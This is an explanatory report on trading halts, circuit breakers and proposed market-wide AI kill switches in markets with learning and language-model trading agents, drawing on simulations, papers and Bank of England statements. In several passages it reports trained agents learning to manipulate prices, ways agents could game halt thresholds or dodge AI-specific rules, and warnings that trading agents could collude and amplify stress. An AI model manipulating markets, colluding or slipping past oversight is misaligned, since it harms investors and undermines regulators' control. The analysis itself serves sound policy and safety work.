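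Zhou, Chen and Wei (2026), in *Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets*, trained one large trader in a simulated market with 20,000 small ones who follow recent prices. The large trader learned to push the price up and down repeatedly and earned an average of 37.7% over 2,000 trading days, or about 4% a year. The cycle depended on price impact following a square-root law, as in Kohli's simulation. In the paper's simplified equations for the simulation, there was no lasting cycle when the price moved in proportion to trade size.

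The simulated market's 10% daily price limit hardly affected the manipulation, which returned 36.7% with the limit and 37.6% without it, a difference that chance could explain. Each cycle lasted about 222 trading days, far too long for a rule against sudden moves to interrupt. However, Zhou and colleagues didn't retrain the agent after removing the limit, and a retrained agent might have learned to exploit larger daily price moves.

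A learner can also miss a profitable strategy that it rarely tries. When Tran and Yu trained small language models to set prices, none learned to start a price war against a rival that kept undercutting it, even though this would have been profitable. After the researchers forced price wars during training, the models learned to start them, mostly in situations like the forced ones. A test in which agents fail to exploit a circuit breaker is therefore weak evidence that the rule is safe. An LLM agent that has read about a weakness might not need to find it by chance.

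### When learners meet a well-designed rule

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that designs rules for people who pursue their own interests. A rule is incentive compatible if nobody can gain by misreporting what they want or otherwise gaming it. Pro-rata withdrawal caps fail this test because investors can withdraw more by exaggerating their requests. A cap on each investor's own withdrawals removes that incentive.

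Incentive compatibility makes honest behavior the most profitable choice, but it doesn't ensure that a learner will discover this. Learners judge an action by what it has earned before, and those earnings can give a false picture. Researchers often study agents whose regret is small, where regret after $T$ rounds is

$$\max_a\sum_{t=1}^{T}u_t(a)-\sum_{t=1}^{T}u_t(a_t).$$

Here $u_t(a)$ is what action $a$ would have earned in round $t$, and $a_t$ is the action the agent took. A no-regret learner is one whose average regret per round shrinks toward zero, so in the long run it does about as well as if it had always taken the best single action.

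A learner can meet this guarantee and still miss profits. Suppose an option pays $1 a round for 100 rounds and then loses $1 a round for another 100. Its average stays positive until the end, so a learner that picks the option with the best average keeps choosing it and finishes with nothing. The learner's regret is zero, because never choosing the option would also have earned nothing. A player who understood the pattern would have stopped halfway with $100.

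*Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman et al., 2018) showed how much a seller can gain from such learners. Suppose an item is worth $1 to a buyer in half of all rounds and $2 in the rest. A seller facing a rational buyer can earn at most $1 a round on average, either by charging $1 every time or by charging $2 and selling half the time. If the buyer favors whichever bid has earned the most so far, as several standard algorithms do, the seller can earn almost $1.50, the item's full average value to the buyer. The seller offers generous terms at first and worsens them later, while the buyer's scores still reflect the good early rounds. The paper also presents a no-regret algorithm that prevents this, which developers can use to protect their agents.

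A circuit breaker can create the same pattern by accident. Buying at every reopening might make money for years and then lose heavily in a real collapse. A liquidity fee might make staying the better choice in every crisis. But if the fee comes after 1,000 days of free withdrawals, an agent that doesn't distinguish crises from calm days will hardly change its scores for staying and withdrawing.

A designer can also use the way agents learn for a good purpose. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang et al., 2023) studies a designer who pays players to move them toward a chosen outcome. Once the players have learned to behave as intended, the designer needs to make few payments, so the average payment per round can shrink toward zero.

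The redemption game of Anand and colleagues shows how this could work (the calculation is new). At $\theta=0.6$, redeeming pays 1 and staying pays between 0.79 and 1.20, depending on how many others leave. If a sponsor promises that staying will pay at least 1.05, staying is better whatever the others do. The sponsor pays up to 0.26 per remaining investor while the agents are learning, and nothing once they all stay.

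Zhang and co-authors proved that no fixed total budget can guarantee success over an unlimited number of rounds, because no-regret learners can keep making mistakes after the money runs out. The method also needs many rounds, but a real run may happen only once. The theorem doesn't cover the Q-learning agents that abandoned a healthy fund after a series of defaults, because they were not no-regret learners.

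### Triggers that are harder to game

A sharp threshold rewards gaming because a small change in trading can have a large effect. Suppose a fund suspends withdrawals for ten days if requests exceed 5% of its assets. Additional requests worth 0.1% of assets can change everyone's wait from nothing to ten days. If the fund instead delayed payment by one day for each percentage point above 5%, the same requests would add less than two and a half hours. Investors would still have some reason to leave early, but far less reason to compete over the last 0.1%. But delays would be more common, and staff would have no single moment at which to step in.

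Some exchanges keep their thresholds secret. Deutsche Börse, for example, has not disclosed the width of the price corridors that trigger volatility interruptions on its Xetra trading system. Traders know that a large enough move will start an auction, but not exactly how large the move must be.

Trading agents that record past price falls and halts can soon work out a secret threshold if it stays fixed. If they know the threshold is between 5% and 10%, for example, a fall of 6.4% without a halt and a halt at 7.2% narrow the range to 0.8 percentage points. They can learn faster if an exchange uses the same threshold for many shares.

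A threshold that changes at random reveals less. Suppose an exchange draws a new threshold for a market-wide halt every morning, with every value between 4% and 10% equally likely. If the market has fallen $x$ percent without a halt, and $x$ is at least 4, the chance that the next tenth of a point will trigger one is

$$\frac{0.1}{10-x}.$$

This chance is 2% after a fall of 5% and 10% after a fall of 9%. An agent with low selling costs might sell after the 5% fall and one with higher costs after the 9% fall, so their sales would no longer arrive together. But randomness spreads out the selling only if the agents differ. Thousands of agents with the same model and the same costs would all sell after a fall of 5%, earlier than they would need to under a public threshold of 7%.

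Secrecy and randomness also make markets less predictable for people who aren't trying to exploit the rule. A pension fund can't plan its trades around an unknown threshold, and a broker can't tell clients when they might be unable to sell. Secrecy is unfair to small investors, because the firms that trade most see the most halts and can estimate the threshold best. Exchange staff who know the threshold could leak it, and traders who lose money may suspect that the exchange chose it to favor someone.

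An exchange could remove some of that suspicion by publishing the method of the draw. It could also publish a coded fingerprint of the day's threshold each morning, then reveal the threshold after the close. Anyone could then check that the two matched, which would prove that the exchange hadn't changed the threshold after trading began. Nobody could work out the threshold from the fingerprint during the day, though it could still leak.

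If a charge equals the harm a trade causes, its formula doesn't need to be secret, because the easiest way to reduce the charge is to reduce the harm. Suppose a $100 million fund loses $10,000 when it sells 1% of its assets in a day, and the cost rises with the square of the amount sold. Withdrawing 4% at once costs the fund $160,000, while withdrawing 1% a day for four days costs it $40,000. If the investor pays the full cost either way, splitting the withdrawal saves the investor $120,000 and costs the other investors nothing. Under partial swing pricing, the other investors could have to pay the $40,000 if the withdrawal is split.

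Such a charge also suits agents that learn, because it applies on ordinary days as well as in crises, so they experience it regularly. But its accuracy depends on the fund's estimate of the harm, and an agent large enough to move the bond prices behind that estimate could lower its own charge. The fund could make this harder by averaging prices over several days, but the charge would then be too low when selling costs jumped.

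## Testing a rule in a simulated market

Researchers test new trading halts in agent-based simulations, in which many individually programmed traders interact and their trades set the price. They use simulations because they cannot crash a real market to see whether a halt works, and because data from before the rule may mislead once agents adapt to it.

### How a simulated test works

A simulated market needs a way to turn orders into prices, and the more realistic way is an order book, the list of orders waiting at each price. Suppose buyers want 100 shares at $99.90, 200 at $99.80 and 300 at $99.50. A sale of 400 shares fills the first two orders and part of the third, so the highest price a buyer is offering drops by 40 cents. If a halt gives buyers time to add orders for another 300 shares at $99.80, the same sale lowers that price by only 10 cents.

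A price-impact rule replaces the list of orders with a formula, as in Kohli's market and Wang and Saxena's. Such rules are fast and easy to analyze. But buyers can't gather during a halt unless the designer writes that into the formula, so these markets are poorly suited to testing a reopening auction.

The designer then adds traders. Most models include value traders and trend-followers, and many also include market makers and high-frequency traders. A shock, such as a large sale, a batch of mistaken orders or a false headline, starts the disruption.

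To separate the effect of the halt from luck, the designer runs the market twice from the same seed, the number that starts the computer's random-number generator. Both runs get the same shock and the same noise, but only one has the halt. But if the halt makes one trader skip a turn, every later trader may receive a random number meant for another, so the noise no longer matches between the runs. Kohli prevents this by drawing the share returns, the clients' characteristics and the agents' views from separate streams of random numbers.

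A test should measure at least three things. Depth is how far the price falls below the share's true value, which only a simulator knows. Recovery is how long the price takes to regain, say, half of the fall, counting the minutes of the halt. Welfare is what the traders gain or lose. For each client, Kohli measures it as

$$\bar r-\frac{\gamma}{2}\sigma^2,$$

where $\bar r$ is the yearly return after trading costs, $\sigma$ is its volatility and $\gamma$ is the client's dislike of risk. A client with a 6% return, 15% volatility and a $\gamma$ of 4 scores 1.5%. A halt can improve one measure and worsen another, for instance by making a crash shallower but longer.

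### Reproducing the crash of 2010

In *Understanding Flash Crash Contagion and Systemic Risk*, Paulin, Calinescu and Wooldridge (2018) rebuilt a simulation of the 2010 flash crash that Paddrik and others had published in 2012. At full scale it has 6,500 small traders, 2,500 traders with their own view of the share's value, 1,600 opportunistic traders, 320 market makers and 16 high-frequency traders. A large seller follows the rule used in 2010, selling up to 9% of the previous minute's volume. When the seller placed an order every ten seconds on average, a crash followed within about two minutes. Longer gaps between orders made crashes less likely.

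The steepness of the simulated crash depended on how far from the best price traders could place orders. Paddrik's traders could place them only within ten price steps, so the market had no stub quotes and the price fell too gently. Paulin and colleagues let the small traders place orders up to 1,000 steps away, and the price fell as steeply as in real crashes.

Paulin and colleagues then connected 50 shares through 50 funds that had bought them with borrowed money. A crash in one share made lenders demand repayment, so the funds sold everything they held. Crashes spread to other shares within minutes, and when funds began to default, usually all of them did. In the main high-debt setting, letting funds exceed their debt limit by 3% before they had to sell nearly stopped the spread. They concluded that precautions would probably work better than reactions.

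The top speed of this contagion is unclear because the paper's figures conflict. It equates about 200 crashes a minute with a five-minute gap between the first crash and the point at which 80% of the affected shares had crashed. By its own formula, that rate among 50 shares would give a gap of only about 12 seconds. A fall of 1.3% in one second also triggered a five-second auction in that share. Crashes spread despite the auctions, but the researchers never ran the simulation without them, so the results don't show whether they helped.

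### What earlier simulations found about halts and fees

In *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges*, Mizuta and Yagi tested 35 combinations of threshold and time window, with 100 runs of each. For a fixed period, 15% of traders' orders became mistaken sell orders. When the rule was too loose to have an effect, the price fell 20.5%. A halt triggered by a 1% fall within 10,000 time steps limited the drop to 3.2%, while one triggered by a 5% fall within 5,000 steps made almost no difference.

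Much of the success comes from time passing during the halts. The mistaken orders end on schedule whether or not the market is open, so a long halt leaves them little time to do damage. Stop-loss selling also fades during a halt, because the model assumes that traders use the time to reassess the share. An AI agent that still tries to sell when trading resumes would violate that assumption.

*Rock around the Clock* (2014) introduced a simulated market with 10,000 slow traders and 100 fast ones, in which flash crashes arise without an outside shock, and suggested using it to test halts. Jacob Leal and Napoletano (2016) ran such tests in *Market Stability vs. Market Resilience*. They defined a flash crash as a fall of at least 5% followed by a recovery within 30 minutes, and ran the simulation 50 times for each setting.

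| Rule | Crashes per run | Average length, minutes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.6 | 7.1 |
| Five-minute halt after a 5% move | unchanged by design | 13.3 |
| 5% price limit with a five-minute halt | 0 | – |
| Fast traders pay 0.1% to cancel an order early | 1.8 | 9.3 |
| Fast traders pay a 1% tax on trades | 3.1 | 8.8 |
| Fast traders' orders must stand for 20 minutes | 1.0 | 26.3 |

In the simulated market, fast traders both cause crashes and end them, so rules that restrain these traders make crashes rarer but longer.

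The halt made crashes about six minutes longer, and five of those minutes were presumably the halt itself. It had little chance of doing better, because no trader in this market uses a halt to reconsider or to raise money. The price limit eliminated crashes only because it blocks a 5% fall, and the study defines a crash as a 5% fall.

A rule could also reduce the crash count by delaying recoveries, because a price that takes 31 minutes to recover is not a flash crash under this definition. The average counts seem to leave out runs without a crash. An average over 50 runs must be a multiple of 0.02, and the unrounded average with no rule, 4.636, is not. The table therefore can't show how often a rule prevented crashes altogether.

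### Markets with language-model traders

*Simulating Financial Market via Large Language Model based Agents* (2024) checked an early market of this kind against four scenarios, including an interest-rate cut and a large trader's orders. *Integrating Large Language Models in Financial Investments and Market Analysis* (2025) describes TwinMarket, which adds news and a social network and can produce crashes driven by rumors.

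*Can Large Language Models Trade?* (Lopez-Lira, 2025) describes an open-source simulated market with an order book. In the main version, eight traders running on GPT-4o trade for 15 to 20 rounds. Each prompt assigns a role, such as value investor or market maker, and lists prices, waiting orders and the trader's holdings. The share pays an average dividend of $1.40 a round and cash earns 5%, so the share is worth $1.40/0.05 = $28. The price rose toward $28 when trading began at $14, but it was still far above $28 after 15 rounds when trading began at $56. Two of the eight traders had instructions to be optimistic and no trader had instructions to be pessimistic, which may partly explain the difference.

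This design would need changes before it could test a five-minute halt. Because language models are slow, the market advances in rounds, and traders act in random order within each round. A round has no length in minutes, and a fast program has no advantage over a slow one. This matters because Belcak, Calliess and Zohren (2020), in *Fast Agent-Based Simulation Framework of Limit Order Books*, found that delays in processing orders markedly changed the effect of a large trade. Lopez-Lira's design does allow fixed-rule traders in the same market as language models, and by November 2025 it also included scenarios with aggressive short selling and with social manipulation.

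In *Agent-Based Simulation of a Financial Market with Large Language Models* (2025), a language model decides whether to buy or sell, but a formula sets the order's price because language models can make mistakes with numbers. In a test of a trading halt, that formula would determine how low traders bid when the market reopened, regardless of how cautious the model was.

LLM traders are also unreliable stand-ins for people. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) tested them in a type of experimental market where people usually produce bubbles and crashes. Prices mostly stayed near the true value, so there would be no crash for a halt to stop. But Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, found that LLMs rely too heavily on past trends continuing when they make forecasts, while the returns of individual shares tend to reverse.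 If LLMs played the human investors in a simulation, that bias could make them sell more after a halt than people would.

### Why realistic prices are not enough

Designers usually check a simulated market against known features of real prices. Two common ones are fat tails, where very large moves are more frequent than a bell curve predicts, and volatility clustering, where turbulent periods tend to last. Mizuta and Yagi checked only these two, to keep their model simple.

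If a simulated market matches the record of ordinary trading days, that is little evidence that it will be accurate during a halt. Two simulated markets could behave identically while trading is open, but during a halt sellers might cancel their orders in one and add more in the other. The rule would then appear to work in one market and fail in the other. Only data from real halts could show which simulation is right, and no such data exist for a market dominated by AI agents.

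Common statistics can miss important behavior even while trading is open. *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026) proves that volatility, turnover and the frequency of losses can't distinguish agents that steady a market from agents that destabilize it. The order of price changes can distinguish them. A share that moves +1%, −1%, +1%, −1% is as volatile as one that moves +1%, +1%, −1%, −1%, but the first reverses after every move, while the second tends to continue in the same direction. The paper also finds that a uniform fee can deter trend-chasers but never attracts stabilizing trades, whereas paying market makers does attract them.

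A halt could pass a test with one language model and fail with its successor, so a tester would have to record the exact version and repeat the test after each major update.

The agents' prompts affect the result just as much. Lopez-Lira's traders followed their instructions even when doing so lost them money, so a tester who tells ten agents to act as market makers has nearly guaranteed that there will be bids when trading reopens. Changing the prompt was also enough to make Hansen and Lee's traders follow the crowd.

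Temperature, which controls how random the agents' answers are, affects how many of them act together. If 100 agents each have an independent 50% chance of selling, between 40 and 60 will sell in about 96% of runs. If they all give the same answer, all 100 will sell in about half the runs and none will sell in the rest. A low temperature makes identical answers more likely, so the same halt could seem unnecessary at one temperature and fail to contain the selling at another.

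A model may also have learned about a crisis from its training data. In a replay of March 2020, agents trained on accounts of how quickly shares recovered might buy during the halt, making the halt look successful. A replay of China's 2016 halts could have the opposite effect. A tester can check for this by running the same price path twice, once with real names and dates and once with invented ones, much as Wang and Saxena did with a known hoax.

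### A plan for testing a five-minute halt

Suppose an exchange is considering a halt that starts when a share falls 5% below its price five minutes earlier, lasts five minutes and ends with an auction. The test market should have an order book, realistic delays for each kind of trader, and buyers who can run out of money or leave. The tests should cover calm hours, a false headline, a large sale and a genuine fall in the share's value.

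The tester would first run the market with one kind of agent at a time (fixed-rule traders, Q-learning agents or LLM agents), and then with mixtures, such as equal thirds or 80% of one kind. Mixtures matter because one kind of agent can start a price fall that another kind deepens.

Agents that know about the halt may rush to sell before it. To measure this, the tester can vary separately whether the halt exists and whether agents expect it. These crash rates are invented to show how the comparison works:

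| | No halt | Halt |
|---|---|---|
| Agents don't expect a halt | 10% | 5% |
| Agents expect a halt | 14% | 9% |

In this simulated market, 10% of runs crash without a trading halt. The halt prevents crashes in 5% of runs, but the expectation of a halt causes crashes in another 4%, so a public rule would lower the crash rate only to 9%. A test with agents unaware of the rule would show a drop to 5%, exaggerating the benefit fivefold.

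A Q-learning agent "expects" a halt if it can observe how close the price is to the threshold and has learned what happens there. For an LLM agent, the tester can put the rule in the prompt. If the prompt omits the rule, the agent may still expect a halt, since the model has probably read about real ones. Using an invented exchange would make this less likely, and the tester could ask the agents afterward what they had thought would happen after a 5% fall.

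The tester should try the halt on Q-learning agents that trained without it, then retrain them with the halt in force and test again. The first test shows what might happen in the rule's first days, and the second shows what might happen once agents have adapted. Separate training runs can also produce agents that behave differently, so 18 market runs with each of 25 separately trained groups would be more informative than 450 runs with one group.

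The tester would repeat the test with thresholds of 3% and 7%. Lower thresholds cause more false halts. Paired runs make these easy to identify because they show what the price would have done without the halt, which a real exchange cannot observe. If the price falls 5.2% in the run without the halt and recovers within two minutes, the halt in the matching run was unnecessary.

### How many runs are enough

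Suppose the share crashes in 10% of runs without the halt and 5% with it. In 50 pairs of runs, we would expect about five crashes without the halt and two or three with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Only pairs with different outcomes help separate the two rates. If the halt made no difference, each such pair would be equally likely to favor either side. The chance that six such pairs would all favor the same side is $2\times(1/2)^6\approx 3\%$, which is below the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. If the halt prevents a crash in 5% of pairs and never causes one, finding six pairs with different outcomes takes about 120 pairs on average.

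A test of exactly that size would often find fewer than six, and a halt may also cause some crashes. Let $b$ be the share of pairs in which only the run without the halt crashes, and $c$ the share in which only the run with the halt does. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the tester needs about

$$n\approx 7.84\times\frac{b+c-(b-c)^2}{(b-c)^2}$$

pairs, where 7.84 is the standard factor for that chance and the 5% limit.

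| | $b$ | $c$ | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The halt never causes a crash | 5% | 0% | 149 |
| The halt causes a few crashes | 6% | 1% | 212 |
| Sharing a seed has no effect | 9.5% | 4.5% | 431 |

The last case could apply to LLM agents, because identical prompts can produce different answers even at temperature zero. The tester can check for this by running the market twice from the same seed without a halt and counting how often the outcomes differ. Planning for 450 pairs would be prudent. Detecting a fall from 10% to 9% would take about 13,500 pairs if sharing a seed had no effect.

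Running that many pairs with live models is expensive. If 100 LLM agents each decide every four minutes for an hour, 450 pairs require 1.35 million decisions for each setting. The tester could first measure how often the model sells in typical situations, as Wang and Saxena did, and use live decisions only for settings with close results.

Measuring the rate of false halts takes even more runs. If none occurs in 450 calm hours, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 450 hours. For 5,000 stocks that each trade six and a half hours a day, that would allow up to 217 false halts a day, compared with about 43 real LULD pauses a day in 2025. Ruling out more than 43 false halts a day would take about 2,300 calm hours without one.

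### Deciding in advance what counts as success

The tester should write down the pass rule before seeing any results. For example, the halt might pass only if it meets these conditions with every population, including retrained learners and agents that expect the halt:

- Crashes after the false headline and the large sale are significantly rarer than in a market where no halt exists and no agent expects one.
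- The average fall is no deeper.
- The price regains half of its fall no more than ten minutes later than it would without the halt.
- After a genuine fall in value, the price comes within 1% of the new value within ten minutes of reopening.
- No false halt occurs in 2,300 calm hours.

Requiring a circuit breaker to work with every simulated population of agents is strict, but an exchange can't choose its traders. If the halt fails only with agents that expect it, the exchange could try a shorter halt or a different threshold.

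Each additional version of a rule that is tested raises the chance that one will pass by luck. If a tester tries 20 versions of a halt that does nothing, on average one will appear to have a significant effect, good or bad, at the 5% level. The tester should therefore choose the best version on one set of random seeds and apply the pass rule to a new set.

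## Who sets, watches and triggers a market-wide stop

No single authority can stop trading everywhere. Exchanges, regulators, fund managers, brokers and central banks each control part of the financial system, but an AI agent may trade in several parts at once.

### Who can stop what today

The powers in this table already exist, and none of them depends on whether the trader is a person or a program.

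| Who holds the power | What they can stop | What starts it |
|---|---|---|
| US exchanges | One share, or all share trading | Mostly automatic price triggers, under rules the SEC has approved |
| European exchanges | Trading on their own venue | Triggers that each exchange sets |
| Market regulators | One security or, in the US, all share trading | A decision by officials |
| Fund managers | Withdrawals from their own fund | A decision by the manager or board, or a cap in the fund's terms |
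| Brokers | Their own customers' orders | Automatic checks or staff |
| Central banks | Nothing directly, but they can supply cash | Mostly a decision by officials |

Only the automatic triggers are fast enough for a crash that lasts minutes. The SEC can suspend trading in one security for up to ten business days. It can also suspend all share trading for up to 90 days, but only after the president says he does not disapprove. That power suits a war or a terrorist attack, but the worst of the 2010 flash crash would have been over before the SEC could reach the president.

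Central banks intervene by buying assets or lending money rather than by halting trading. When the prices of British government bonds, known as gilts, collapsed in September 2022, the Bank of England bought £19.3 billion of them in just over two weeks. It had no trading halt available, because gilts trade mainly through dealers and not on an exchange.

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC) looks for threats to the whole UK financial system. It can't halt trading itself, but it can recommend action to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British exchanges and whose chief executive sits on the committee. If the Bank wanted a new market-wide stop, other institutions would have to build and operate it.

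### Where a stop does not reach

Suppose an agent has borrowed against a portfolio of US shares, London-listed funds and bitcoin. US exchanges halt share trading, and the lender demands cash. The agent can't sell the shares, so it sells the funds and bitcoin. The halt has moved the selling into markets that may be less able to absorb it.

Regulators have closed part of this gap within single markets. In the US, a pause in trading a share applies on every exchange. In the European Union, other venues have to follow one venue's suspension in certain cases, such as suspected market abuse or undisclosed inside information, but not just because the price moved sharply on that venue. Guidance issued in 2018 by IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, recommends better communication between venues that trade the same or related instruments, but doesn't set a common trigger.

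Crypto markets have no common halt. They trade around the clock on many exchanges, and each exchange decides when to stop. Much of the trading uses borrowed money, and the exchanges' software closes a customer's position once the collateral no longer covers the loan. The software sells by formula, much like portfolio insurance in 1987. In October 2025, after President Trump threatened new tariffs on China, exchanges closed about $19 billion of positions this way within a day.

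One exchange could do little by pausing alone, because prices would keep moving elsewhere and its customers' collateral might run out before it reopened. Some platforms also sell tokens that track US shares, so traders can keep pushing down the price of a token while the share is halted.

Borders make this harder. *New AI models pose risk to global financial system* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Andrew Bailey, the Bank of England's governor, told the G20 group of large economies that risks from the most advanced AI would not stop at national borders. Selling doesn't always spread between countries, though. According to the November issue of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), hedge funds cutting their borrowing contributed to a rise in French government bond yields but had a limited effect on gilts. Many of these funds follow similar strategies in several countries,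 so the outcome could be worse next time.

### From each firm's kill switch to a market-wide one

The Bank of England has discussed an AI-related market stop more openly than most authorities, and its position has changed considerably in two years. In May 2024, Jonathan Hall, an external member of the FPC, gave his personal views in a speech, *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024). He warned that complex trading algorithms could react to shocks in similar ways, or learn that turmoil is profitable and add to it. He wanted each firm to control its own algorithms. Global Trading's report on the speech, also titled *Monsters in the deep?*, quotes him as saying that algorithms need internal stop limits and human oversight from outside, including a kill switch. He would hold the manager responsible if an algorithm did harm.

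In October 2025 Hall told Members of Parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that point. If the Bank became concerned, it would tend to speak to the firms first and then to regulators (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). Parliament's Treasury Committee thought the Bank too passive. In a letter of 1 April 2026, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Sarah Breeden, the deputy governor for financial stability, rejected the committee's description of the Bank's approach as "wait and see". Reuters reported in *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) that the Bank was simulating AI agents that sell together under stress.

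Breeden (2026) went further in *Agents of change*, delivered at the European Central Bank's annual forum in Portugal on 30 June 2026. She said the question was now both whether firms could use models well and whether the financial system could observe and contain what the models did together. One possible answer was a guardrail, similar to a circuit breaker or kill switch, that would limit or stop trading across the market "if faulty AI models cause market meltdown".

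Seers (2026) listed this among the measures the Bank was considering. Breeden was more tentative in the speech itself. She said that the Bank's simulation work could explore whether such guardrails were needed, and she gave no trigger, legal basis or timetable. She also raised the alternatives of making markets more resilient and writing public policy goals into the agents' objectives.

Breeden also said that existing rules were not written with autonomous agents in mind, and that involving a person in every action was unlikely to be realistic. Hall's kill switch is compatible with this, because a person who cannot approve thousands of orders a minute can still shut off the program that sends them. But that person has to notice the problem in time, and sees only one firm's orders.

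The simulations, called Project Logos, use language-model agents as portfolio managers in an artificial market. The Bank runs them with Germany's Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements to find out which features of an agent's design cause herding. The answer affects who should be able to trigger a market-wide stop, because each firm can correct its own prompts if those are the main cause, but no firm can fix herding that comes from a shared model on its own.

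Hall returned to the subject on 11 November 2026 with *Principals and Agents*, listed in the Bank of England's *Speeches*. According to *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026), he warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of buy and sell orders. The last danger is a problem for anyone designing a halt, because the market needs buyers when it reopens.

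In its latest statement, published on 26 November, the FPC says recent incidents have shown how hard it is to align and control single agents and groups of them. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the committee also thinks agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments, even if each one does what its owner intended. The committee still considers the use of agents in the most important financial functions limited. It wants safeguards to grow as firms give agents more authority, but it does not propose a halt.

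### What other authorities have offered

Most international work concerns how individual firms manage AI. In June 2026, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators from the largest economies, consulted on sound practices for adopting AI. The 12 practices include management oversight, testing and incident handling, according to Business Quarter. Good testing makes a bank less likely to use a faulty model, but the bank can't learn from its own tests whether many other banks have bought the same model.

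In its October 2024 *Global Financial Stability Report*, the International Monetary Fund suggested that regulators and exchanges consider whether they need new or modified ways to respond to flash crashes that start with AI trading. In the United States, the SEC withdrew a proposed rule on brokers' predictive software in June 2025. That rule dealt with conflicts of interest, so its withdrawal is little indication of how the SEC would treat a crash.

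### What a supervisor would need to see

Anand and colleagues propose in an ECB paper that supervisors find out which kinds of AI are used by investors. This would help because a fee that keeps an LLM agent in a sound fund may not keep a Q-learning agent there. A supervisor who knew only that AI agents held 40% of a fund would not know how those agents would respond to the fee.

Current surveys sort agents by how much freedom they have. In the Bank and FCA's October 2026 survey, many firms had agents that only support human decisions, 46% had agents that can act within set restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and a few allowed broad autonomy. These figures don't show how the agents learn, which model they run on or how much money they control.

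A register of models would also be too slow to trigger a halt, which requires a supervisor to see orders as they arrive. If the 400 agents in Wang and Saxena's false-headline test were spread evenly over 20 brokers, each broker would see 20 customers sell 300 shares each, or 6,000 shares in four minutes, which looks unremarkable. Only someone who sees the orders at all 20 brokers would know that agents are selling 120,000 shares.

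Some of the tools for monitoring AI agents across a market already exist. MiFID II requires European exchanges to be able to identify which orders come from algorithms and which algorithm created each one. But two firms can run differently named algorithms on the same language model, and exchanges can't tell this from the labels. The United States has a database of orders from all its share and options markets, the Consolidated Audit Trail, but firms have until the next morning to report, so regulators can use it to reconstruct a crash but not to stop one.

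Business Quarter reports that when agents act for consumers, institutions will need to establish which system started a transaction, whom it represented and what authority it had. If institutions also recorded the underlying model, a broker could block orders from one faulty model without freezing every automated account.

Reports from brokers' own automatic stops could provide a faster warning. An order freeze at one broker probably means a local fault, but freezes at 15 out of 20 brokers within a minute mean that something shared has gone wrong, and exchanges should also expect many buyers to be missing. Nobody had such a count in 2010, when trading firms were switching off their programs one by one.

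More data may not make agents predictable. The economist Markus Brunnermeier (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* that AI agents can learn how people think and respond, while people may be unable to interpret the agents' decision rules even in principle. He calls this problem asymmetric understanding. If he is right, supervisors should rely more on records of what agents bought and sold than on the agents' written reasons.

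### Should AI trading have its own halt?

A halt aimed at AI could address the cause of a crash before prices have fallen far. Suppose a model provider releases a faulty update that makes agents treat every profit warning as a bankruptcy. The provider may discover the fault when the market is down 1%. The US market-wide halt would trigger only after a 7% fall, and it would stop everyone, including the people and programs trying to buy. Switching off the faulty version would stop its agents in shares, currencies and crypto, which have no common halt.

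That power would be dangerous because banks might use the same model for fraud checks or customer payments, and agents that were cut off could leave trades half-finished. The July issue of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) stresses the importance of a regime the UK is setting up for technology suppliers that the financial system depends on. The regime is meant to keep their services running, which is nearly the opposite of a kill switch. A provider also can't switch off a model that traders have downloaded, and Breeden said that openly available models may be only four to eight months behind the best closed ones.

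Stopping all AI orders could make a crash worse. Suppose traders want to sell 1,000 shares and buyers want 600, so 60% of the sales can go through. Agents account for 700 of the shares for sale. If they also want to buy 200 of the 600, freezing their orders leaves 300 shares for sale and buyers for 400, so all the remaining sales can go through. But if agents want to buy 500, the freeze leaves buyers for only 100 of the 300 shares, and just a third of the sales can go through. Whoever triggers the halt therefore has to know how much agents are buying as well as how much they are selling.

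Traders would also have a reason to avoid falling under the definition. A firm could have an employee click "approve" on each order, or have a language model write a simple selling rule and then run the rule without the model. The halt also wouldn't cover people who sell on a chatbot's advice, and they far outnumber those who let an agent trade.

Even an accurate monitoring system can raise mostly false alarms if crashes are rare. Suppose a system catches 99% of crashes caused by AI and wrongly raises the alarm on 1% of other days, and that such a crash happens on one day in 1,000. Over 10,000 trading days, or about 40 years, it would catch about ten crashes and raise about 100 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 11 would be real. Stopping the market at every alarm is worthwhile only if a correct stop prevents at least ten times as much harm as a mistaken one causes.

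A mistaken stop does harm. On a day with 1% volatility, the typical price move over 15 minutes is about 0.2%, by the square-root rule used earlier. A fund that urgently needed to sell $1 billion of shares would therefore be exposed to a move of about $2 million in either direction while it waited. Frequent false stops would do longer-lasting harm by giving agents practice at selling before the next one. An attacker who learned what sets off the alarm could also stop the market on purpose.

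A rule that treats all traders alike avoids most of these problems. A price trigger doesn't require anyone to diagnose the cause during a crash, and nobody can avoid it by relabeling an algorithm. It acts later and stops innocent traders along with faulty agents, but there is no sign so far that authorities could tell the two apart in a few minutes.

Brunnermeier proposes segmenting markets so that some preserve a human fallback, which would separate agents from human traders in advance. If agents traded in their own segment, an exchange could close it without having to identify them first. But trading in both segments would be thinner every day, and arbitrage would spread a crash from one to the other unless the exchange halted the arbitrage too.

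A more modest arrangement would keep the price trigger for everyone and use the pause to investigate what moved prices. If staff found a faulty model, exchanges could reopen and block only that model's orders. Orders would need labels that identify the model behind them. Exchanges would also have to agree beforehand on who decides to block a model, because if only one exchange blocked the orders, the agents could send them to another.
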